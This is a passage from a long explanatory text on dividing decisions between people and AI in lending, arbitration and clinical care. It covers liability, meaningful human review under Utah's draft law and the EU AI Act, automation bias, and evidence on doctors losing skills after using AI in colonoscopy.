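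The problem is smaller if the organisation can cut costs as clients leave. If only $50,000 of the cost is fixed and each client adds $150, the price is still $200 with 1,000 clients but rises only to $400 with 200 clients. A lender can cut costs by employing fewer loan officers, but a hospital that needs a radiologist on duty all night has to pay for the whole shift, however few patients ask for one.

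One remedy is for the clients who use the machine to subsidise those who choose a person. In the original example, the 200 could pay $400 each and the other 800 could cover the remaining $120,000 by paying $150 each. The 800 might consider this a fair price for being able to reach a person later. But a competitor that offered only the machine could undercut the organisation by up to $150. A law requiring every provider to offer a person would prevent this, but it would not reduce the cost. A reluctant firm might also comply by employing one overworked reviewer. A government could pay instead, which would move the cost to taxpayers.

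Often the most practical solution is for the same staff to handle both the cases the machine defers and those of clients who choose a human. If the machine defers 200 of its 800 cases, the staff handle 400 in total at $500 each, and the organisation needs them even if no client asks for a human. As the machine improves and defers fewer cases, the cost per case rises, reaching $800 if it defers only 50. The AAA does not face this problem yet because ordinary arbitrations still give its arbitrators plenty of work.

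### Who takes the human route

Ideally, the clients who ask for a person would be those whose cases the machine handles badly, such as the baker with a good explanation. But asking takes time, confidence and some knowledge of the system. Herd and Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), argue that the effort of dealing with public agencies is hardest on people with the fewest resources to cope with it. The same is probably true of a bank's appeal form.

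Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 50 richer and 50 poorer applicants. Thirty of the richer applicants and ten of the poorer ones appeal, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors in both groups. That leaves 26 richer applicants and 42 poorer ones wrongly refused, although the software and the reviewer treated both groups alike. The lender could narrow the gap by having staff review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, or by letting applicants appeal with a phone call.

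A fee for human service does not always favour the rich. If software reads scans more accurately than a radiologist, patients who pay extra for the radiologist get a worse reading than those who can't afford one. The fee is more clearly unfair when the person providing the service has discretion. A bank that charged for a conversation with a loan officer would be selling exceptions to its rules, and the applicants who most needed an exception would often be the least able to pay. That is a good reason to make the conversation free, even if the bank charges for other human services.

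Clients' choices also mislead managers who compare the human and AI services. If people with unusual cases tend to ask for a human, the human service will have a high error rate even when those clients chose well. If managers closed the human service for that reason, its hardest cases would go to the AI.

### When someone else bears the risk

The argument for letting clients choose depends on the assumption that they bear most of the consequences. A patient who prefers a less accurate reading of her mammogram mainly risks her own health, but one who prefers a less accurate test for tuberculosis also puts her family and fellow passengers at risk. The assumption also fails when a parent chooses for a child, because the child will live with the result.

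Lending is a less obvious example. Suppose 100 of a bank's applicants would never repay. The software would mistakenly approve 20 of them, and the loan officers would independently make the same number of mistakes. If all 100 knew whether the software or an officer would approve them and chose accordingly, 36 would get a loan. The losses would fall on the bank and, through higher interest rates, on its other borrowers. The bank can prevent this by deciding for itself whether software or an officer handles each application, and offering a review only to applicants who bring new information.

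Parties to a dispute may soon be able to make such predictions. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on its own submissions, using the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A builder could test a claim privately and agree to the AI only if the simulated result was favourable. The customer can do the same, and since either can refuse, neither can force the other into a forum that favours its own side.

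Mutual consent works for two parties because they have an alternative if one refuses. It would not work for 300 passengers on a plane with an automated co-pilot, because a single objection would ground the flight. A passenger can choose another airline, but the regulator has to decide what is safe enough for everyone on board and for people on the ground.

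## Who answers for a shared decision

Some decisions will go wrong however carefully an organisation divides them between humans and AI, and the people harmed will ask who is responsible. They could mean three different things. *Causal responsibility* belongs to everyone whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm. *Legal liability* is the obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. The *professional duty to explain* is the obligation to tell the client what happened and justify the decision.

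Suppose the man who takes warfarin bleeds badly after his clinic raises his dose. He had started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The software had no record of the antibiotic because the clinic had never connected it to his prescriptions. The maker had designed the software to recommend a dose even without that information. A doctor confirmed the order 20 seconds after it appeared on her screen.

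The software's maker, the clinic and the doctor all helped to cause the overdose. If the patient sues, the doctor's mistake may be the easiest to prove, because she signed the order without asking what else he was taking. But the clinic, as her employer, would usually have to pay for her negligence, and its contract with the maker may limit how much of that money it can get back. As his doctor, she also has to explain the overdose to him, although she can't tell why the software chose that dose and the maker could probably find out.

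### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the person nearest to an automated system for a failure that she had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline that blamed the accident mainly on human error.

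Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks even though a pipe kept clogging, and workers had instructions to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators made the wrong decision partly because other people had decided what information they could see.

Official rules can have the same effect. Elish points out that under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, only the pilot is left to blame. Federal rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have kept applying them as automation has taken over more of the flying.

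Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Her examples illustrate an idea about public perceptions of blame, but they do not show how often operators lose lawsuits over errors they could not have prevented.

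### Why someone has to answer

Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. There is also a practical argument for naming someone, since people in the clinic have little reason to look for a wrong dose if none of them stands to lose from one.

In a model by Huang and colleagues, a worker delegated every task to a less accurate AI and did not check its output, because she lost only 6 units from a failure. If the other figures stayed the same and she still did no checking, she would go back to working by hand once she lost more than 32 units from a failure. The success rate for clients would then rise from 65% back to 75%.

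The penalty works in this example because the worker can do the task better than the AI. If she could neither do it herself nor recognise the AI's errors, a larger penalty would leave the success rate unchanged and make her job less attractive. The argument for naming someone therefore applies only to a person or company that can do something about the errors.

### What control requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page describes a similar aim for the state's law on AI and liability: to put responsibility "where the real decision was made, rather than on whoever is easiest to name".

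To have real control over the warfarin dose, the doctor needs time to examine the order, information that would reveal a mistake, the competence to recognise it, and the power to refuse the order without suffering for it. If she had half an hour to confirm 90 orders, and reading a patient's record properly takes two minutes, she could examine 15 and would have to sign or reject the other 75 more or less unread. Her screen did not show that the patient's list of medicines was missing, so she lacked information as well as time. She may have had the competence and a button marked "reject", but neither would have helped much.

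Nominal review fails this test, but who should answer depends on why it fails. If the clinic allowed two minutes for each order and the doctor chose to spend 20 seconds, she had control and did not use it. If the clinic allowed only 20 seconds, its managers in effect decided that nobody would examine most orders, and they should answer for that decision. The record of the order would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would also need to know how many orders the doctor had that day and what happened to colleagues who worked more slowly.

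The test also divides responsibility according to what each party controlled. The doctor can control one patient's dose, the clinic can control the doctor's workload and the software's access to records, and the maker can control what the software does when information is missing.

### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, the Utah office and a state representative published draft language for the 2027 session that would write much of this test into law. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

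| Class | What the system does | Where it could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | Generally |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

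These temporary agreements can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation, in return for regular audits. Under the draft, they could not waive liability for malpractice.

To count as meaningful, a review must take place before the patient receives the output. A licensed provider has to judge that particular output for that particular patient, and must be free to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

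- checking only a sample of the outputs
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that nobody left part of a form blank
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- relying on a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow her to judge each output properly.

The last exclusion covers the warfarin doctor with 90 orders, and the fourth matches Liu and Liu's view that a doctor's silence does not authorise anything. The second would affect an arrangement Utah has already approved. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a prescription-refill service in which clinicians will at first review each refill before it reaches the patient, and in later phases only afterwards.

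Checking a sample is still useful. If an update makes the software recommend doses that are 10% too high, a doctor who studies 50 orders closely may notice the pattern sooner than one who glances at 500. But sampling leaves the other orders unreviewed, so a hospital could use it to monitor the software but not to claim that a clinician had reviewed every patient's dose.

If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health-care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the right or practical ability to deploy, configure, direct, limit or switch off the system. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital might therefore count as a controller if it configures the system.

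A patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. This protects patients if the developer is a start-up with little money, but the hospital might pay the whole sum for a design error it could not have found, unless it can recover some of the money from the developer. In *Frontiers of MedTech*, Sundholm (2025) discusses common enterprise liability, a related approach for opaque medical systems. It treats the businesses involved as one enterprise, so patients do not have to work out which one was at fault.

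Disputes could also arise over whether software is assistive or autonomous. The warfarin doctor arguably makes an affirmative decision when she clicks "confirm", which would make the software assistive. But it would be autonomous if her review has to be meaningful, because she has too little time for that. The classification determines whether the clinic may use the software without an agreement with the state, and whether the maker is held responsible as a provider.

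Other parts of the draft are meant to give hospitals and clinicians the control they would be held responsible for. Hospitals would have to record each AI tool's version, its class and the patients it is for. They would also have to record who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it, who is told of a failure, and who answers a legal claim. No one could require a clinician to use the tool as a condition of employment or pay. Hospitals would also have to obtain information about how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose that information.

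State law alone may not allow software to prescribe. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, the law professor Sara Gerke argues that a federal statute requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which, read plainly, means a human. Making a company liable as a provider would not license its software to prescribe.

### Europe and California

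Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring systems and many medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put their names on them, must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

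Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

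Article 14 does more to give overseers information and the power to refuse than to give them enough time. A system's provider can build in an override button and a warning about automation bias, but it doesn't decide how many orders a doctor must confirm in half an hour, so a doctor who knows about the bias may still have no time to resist it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time per case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's emphasis on providers because a system's design and the setting where people use it both contribute to the bias. It also finds the duty to enable awareness of the bias hard to enforce.

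Article 14 also does not determine who compensates the patient. It regulates a product before any injury occurs, whereas Utah's definition of meaningful review would help a court decide who answers for a particular injury.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, so insurers can still automate straightforward approvals and pass the rest to clinicians.

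This gives the patient someone to hold responsible for a refusal, but a clinician who signs hundreds of refusals a day may not have considered any of them. Regulators can look for signs of this. According to the American Medical Association, Maryland requires quarterly reports to its insurance commissioner on whether AI was used in adverse decisions. If refusals that involved AI were reversed on appeal much more often than others, the commissioner would have reason to ask how long clinicians had spent on them.

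From January 2027, a newer California law will require clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs treatment, as Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains. They also may not use AI to carry out independently any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed person. California would therefore forbid some of what Utah allows under its temporary agreements, but it puts a duty on the employer, who sets the workload.

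### How blame changes decisions

A doctor who expects blame for rejecting a correct recommendation will behave differently from one who expects blame for accepting a wrong one. Let *p* be the chance, in the doctor's opinion, that the software is right. Let *A* be the cost to her of accepting a wrong recommendation, and *R* the cost of rejecting a correct one. If she considers only these costs, she accepts when

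*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If both mistakes harm patients equally, patients do best when she accepts any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be right. But if *R* is three times *A*, she accepts anything above 25%, including recommendations she thinks are probably wrong. If *A* is three times *R*, she accepts only those above 75% and rejects some she thinks are probably right. The law can therefore make her override the software too rarely or too often, even if her skill and the software stay the same.

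Nonalgorithmic summarises two experiments on how jurors might assign this blame. In the first, by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

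Study participants judged a radiologist more negligent for disagreeing with a correct AI, unless they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. A radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to act on everything the AI flags, especially since a patient who has an unnecessary second scan is less likely to sue than one with a missed bleed. If hospitals recorded the AI's false-alarm rate, their radiologists would have better evidence to defend a reasonable decision to overrule it.

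In the second experiment, by Bernstein and colleagues (2026), about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. When the radiologist had read it both before and after the AI flagged it, 53% did. Fear of lawsuits may encourage radiologists to read scans before they see the AI's output, even though this takes longer. Participants in both experiments judged written cases and did not sit through a trial, where expert witnesses and discussion with other jurors might have changed their minds.

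Utah's draft would reduce clinicians' legal risk when they accept a wrong recommendation. If a clinician acts on an incorrect output, the court presumes that she met the standard of care unless the output could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer. This is fair to a doctor who could not have known. But as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the presumption does not cover a doctor who reasonably rejects an output that turns out to be correct. Declining to use AI would not in itself be negligent. Since the mock jurors were already inclined to blame doctors who disagreed with a correct AI, the draft could make doctors more reluctant to override the AI.

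Liability also influences how an organisation divides decisions. In the earlier example, Amir and the improved software together read 932 of the 1,000 scans correctly, while the software alone read 950. A software maker might still insist that a doctor confirm every reading, because the doctor would then share the blame. Elish calls people in this position "liability sponges". Utah's draft would make this arrangement less attractive to the maker, because rushed review would not count as meaningful.

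### Insuring autonomous systems

If a company answers for its software as a doctor answers for her patients, patients need to know that it can pay. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group that favours wider use of medical AI, would license the company as a provider and require it to carry a bond and insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. A bill in the Iowa Legislature would also license companies to operate clinical AI services. Utah already asks companies that want a temporary agreement to submit their insurance policy for review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* page.

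Software is harder to insure than doctors because a single fault can affect every patient at once. An insurer that covered 1,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 claim, would expect ten claims a year, or $5 million. If the doctors' mistakes were independent, it would almost never face more than 20 claims. If it instead covered one program with a 1% chance per year of a fault that harms 1,000 patients, at the same cost per patient, its expected loss would still be $5 million, but it would owe $500 million in a year when the fault occurred.

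The insurer would have to either charge more for insuring the program, to cover the cost of holding such large reserves, or limit what it pays. With a limit of $10 million, each of the 1,000 patients would get $10,000 towards a loss of $500,000 unless the company or another controller could pay the rest. A requirement to carry insurance therefore does little to protect patients unless it sets a minimum amount of cover based on how many patients the software treats.

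Insurers can also influence how a company runs its system. They might offer a lower premium if the company releases updates to a few patients first, or stops the software when a patient's medication list is missing. But insurers need data on past claims to know how much such precautions are worth, and autonomous clinical systems are too new to have much. Full cover at a flat premium would weaken the company's reason to prevent errors, so the insurer would probably make the company pay the first part of every claim.

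## Why a division shifts over time

An organisation can settle in advance who decides and who is responsible for the result, but the machine's share of the work rarely stays the same. Managers may increase it openly, for example by raising the limit on loans that software can approve alone. It can also grow without anyone choosing to increase it, such as when a doctor gradually stops reading the orders she confirms.

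### What enlarges the machine's share

In the earlier lending example, a loan officer's review was worth up to $300, because a mistake cost $5,000 and she erred on 4% of applications while the model erred on 10%. Suppose a new version of the model errs on only 6%. Her review is now worth at most $100, so the application still goes to her if her time costs $80. If rising wages push that cost to $120, the model decides instead, even though she is still more accurate.

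Competition can lead firms to drop a review even when the review is worth its cost. Suppose several banks each spend $60 per application on a review that prevents $30 of losses to the bank and $40 of losses to borrowers. A bank that drops the review saves $60 and loses $30, and it can use the difference to offer cheaper loans. Borrowers see the lower price but not the missing review, so the other banks lose customers until they drop the review too.

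More reliable software also gives its reviewers less reason to check its work. A doctor who checks 100 orders a day could find five errors a day if the software is wrong 5% of the time, but only one every ten working days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Both she and her manager see that she spends hours agreeing with the software.

### What holds it back or reverses it

An accident can persuade a hospital or regulator to return decisions to people, but this depends on who gets the blame. If investigators blame the person nearest to the machine, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone", the obvious response is to automate more.

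The law can keep a division fixed however accurate the AI becomes. California, for example, bans insurers from letting software refuse treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Legislators can also loosen such rules, as Britain did. Professional bodies influence the division through training, licences and guidelines. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against using AI in colonoscopy (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors could still use it, but a hospital could not cite the guideline as a reason to require it.

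Clients can stop a division from spreading if it needs their consent, as the slow start of the AAA's AI Arbitrator showed. Most patients and borrowers have less power to refuse.

Finally, an AI system may be used in conditions it was not built for. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad points out that developers train algorithms for a particular moment, and the algorithms may perform worse as the world changes. A lending model trained when interest rates were low might misjudge borrowers when rates rise. The bank could then return those applications to its loan officers, if it still employed some who knew how to assess them.

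Laws and professional rules mostly protect a person's formal authority, but her employer still has a financial reason to give her less time for each case. Where both pressures are strong, she is likely to review the AI's work in name only.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators of industrial plants may be unable to do the work that automation leaves them. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they understand well enough. The operator is left with the rest, which often includes the hardest tasks, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

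Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who once ran a plant by hand becomes slower and clumsier after years of watching the machine do it. She also finds it harder to recall knowledge that she seldom uses, and she can't develop new ways of handling the plant without trying them and seeing the results. Yet she usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She also needs time to find out what the plant has been doing.

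Watching the machine is difficult too. Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if the organisation installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, she can't check those decisions by redoing them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

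Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so an arrangement could work well for years and then fail when the older staff retired. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where operators rarely have to step in, might need the most spending on training.

The argument fits some divisions better than others. A pilot who takes over only in an emergency is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. A radiologist who receives all of a hospital's unusual scans gets plenty of practice at difficult cases but loses the routine scans, from which she may have learned what a healthy lung looks like. Bainbridge gives reasons to expect her to get worse but doesn't estimate how much or how soon.

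### Automation bias and failing vigilance

Automation bias can make people miss a machine's errors even if they have kept their skills. In a flight-simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), pilots received a false warning of an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and all of them shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only reduce an engine's power to idle in response to such a warning, not shut it down.

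*Vigilance* is the ability to keep looking for something that seldom appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite with pictures of galaxies, so the effect is not universal. But a person reviewing the output of good software has a task much like the search with few tools, because errors are rare.

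If reviewers become less vigilant, they can cancel part of the benefit of better software. Suppose software makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 50 reach clients. A new version makes only 100 errors, but the reviewer now catches 70%, so 30 reach clients. The software makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that reach clients falls by only 40%.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

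In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used the rate to look for *skill loss*, a decline in a person's ability to do a task that a machine now usually does.

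In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

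The most troubling alternative explanation is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Counting procedures both with and without AI, they did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the fall almost unchanged, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

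Other details in the study make the cause uncertain. With the AI on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. That gap may be chance. If it is real, either skill loss outweighed the AI's help or something else lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The fall in detection without the AI was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change well within chance. Some of the women's fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

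Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in attention more than in ability, and might be easier to reverse.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, proposed a more favourable reading. Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths might practise spotting them less and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills needed to work without AI. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on, which suggested that the doctors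 were waiting for its marks. The researchers who led the study replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

A Norwegian trial came closer to one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the growth.

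| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither these doctors nor the experienced ones were detectably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to as low as about 23% or a rise to as high as about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The trial also tested something different, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone.

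A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison because its doctors kept using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,712 patients over three years, when half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. However, doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons.

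Henry and East (2026), however, noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the same study had detected 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in an equal number of patients in the rooms with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is plausible, since a growth of that size is hard to miss. But it would also mean that the researchers had not matched the patients as well as they intended, which would weaken the study's favourable findings too.

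The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the colonoscopy results inconsistent. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to measure how their staff perform without AI, but the evidence is still too weak to estimate reliably how much skill they will lose.

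### How skill loss undoes a split

A moderate loss of skill can remove the benefit of a good division. In the earlier example, a hospital gave 9,000 routine scans to a machine, which misread 90 of them, and 1,000 unusual scans to radiologists, who misread 80 (8%), for a total of 170 errors. Alone, the machine would have made 290 errors, because it would have misread 20% of the unusual scans. The table shows what happens if the radiologists get worse and the machine stays the same.

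| Radiologists' error rate on unusual scans | Their errors | Total errors | Errors prevented, compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 170 | 120 |
| 15% | 150 | 240 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 290 | 0 |

At a 15% error rate, the radiologists still help, but they prevent less than half as many errors as before for the same pay. At 20%, they add nothing, and the hospital has no reason based on accuracy to keep them. They reach that point sooner if the machine improves. If its error rate on unusual scans fell to 12%, the radiologists would add nothing once theirs rose to 12%.

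The hospital might not notice the decline, because the machine would still read routine scans as well as before. By the time the radiologists' error rate reached 15%, the overall error rate would have risen only from 1.7% to 2.4%.

Returning all the reading to radiologists would also be hard. Suppose the AI becomes unreliable on images from a new type of scanner, and the hospital asks its radiologists to read everything for a year. If they now misread 20% of the unusual scans and, because they are out of practice, 5% of the routine ones instead of 2%, they would make 650 errors, compared with 260 when they last read all 10,000.

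Skill loss does no harm if nobody needs the skill anymore. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks in Rosenbluth's article whether losing skills matters, since new tools have often made old ones obsolete. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

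Chehade's example ended well because the new methods eventually covered the emergencies too. In the hospital example, the machine's error rate on unusual scans would have to fall to 8% before the radiologists' rate rose above that. If the radiologists lose the skill first, patients are worse off until the machine catches up, which is not guaranteed.

Colonoscopy has not reached that point. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But the AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer, so patients still depend on doctors to spot those unaided. An editorial published with the study warned that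 AI could hide a trainee's weak skills until the trainee had to work without it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested remedies for failing attention more thoroughly than remedies for skill loss. The most popular proposal for preventing skill loss is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge recommended it, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, though they did not test the idea. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, so if their decline was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The Norwegian results leave open the possibility that longer breaks would work better than alternating days, but no study has compared them. Practicing on real patients without AI also denies those patients its help, which is an argument for using simulators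 or old cases with known answers.

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. These audits would not prevent skill loss, but they could reveal it if the hospital had enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 820 from after it. The Polish doctors each averaged about 42 before and 34 after, so an audit like this can assess a department, but assessing an individual doctor would take several years.

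Planted test cases have better support. An organisation slips cases with known errors into the reviewer's work and tells her afterwards which ones she missed. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare items, and most failed. People did miss fewer after a short burst of practice in which the items were common and they learned at once whether they were right. But they also raised more false alarms, because the practice made them readier to report an item without making them better at telling items from clutter. Planted cases might likewise lead a doctor with the final say to reject more correct recommendations.

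The planted cases also have to be as hard as real ones. Mou and colleagues found nine people labelling everyday pictures online who passed the built-in attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

Rotating staff between watching and other work every half-hour protects attention. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people who watched a dial for rare double jumps of its pointer missed more after the first half-hour, but not if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Rotating staff between work with and without the machine is meant to protect skill, but the evidence for it is mixed. Doctors at the Japanese hospital did this for three years and kept their detection rates, while the Polish doctors did something similar and their rates may have fallen.

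A limit on caseload addresses the simplest cause of poor review, lack of time. If the critics of the Polish study are right that its doctors were rushed, a limit would have helped them more than practice without AI. But limits are expensive. The doctor who had half an hour to confirm 90 warfarin orders would need three hours to spend two minutes on each, and a competitor that gave its doctors half an hour would have lower costs. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting the same limit for every clinic, though a limit only gives doctors time to review the orders and doesn't ensure that they do.

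Many organisations could track how often people override the machine using records they already keep, but the override rate alone can mislead them. Suppose the warfarin software is wrong on 10 of every 1,000 orders, and the doctor catches eight. An update then makes it wrong on 40, but she has grown used to agreeing and still catches only eight. If she rejects no correct orders, her override rate is 0.8% both times, while the number of wrong doses that reach patients rises from two to 32. Planted errors would reveal the change, because the share she catches would fall from 80% to 20%.

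## Medicine

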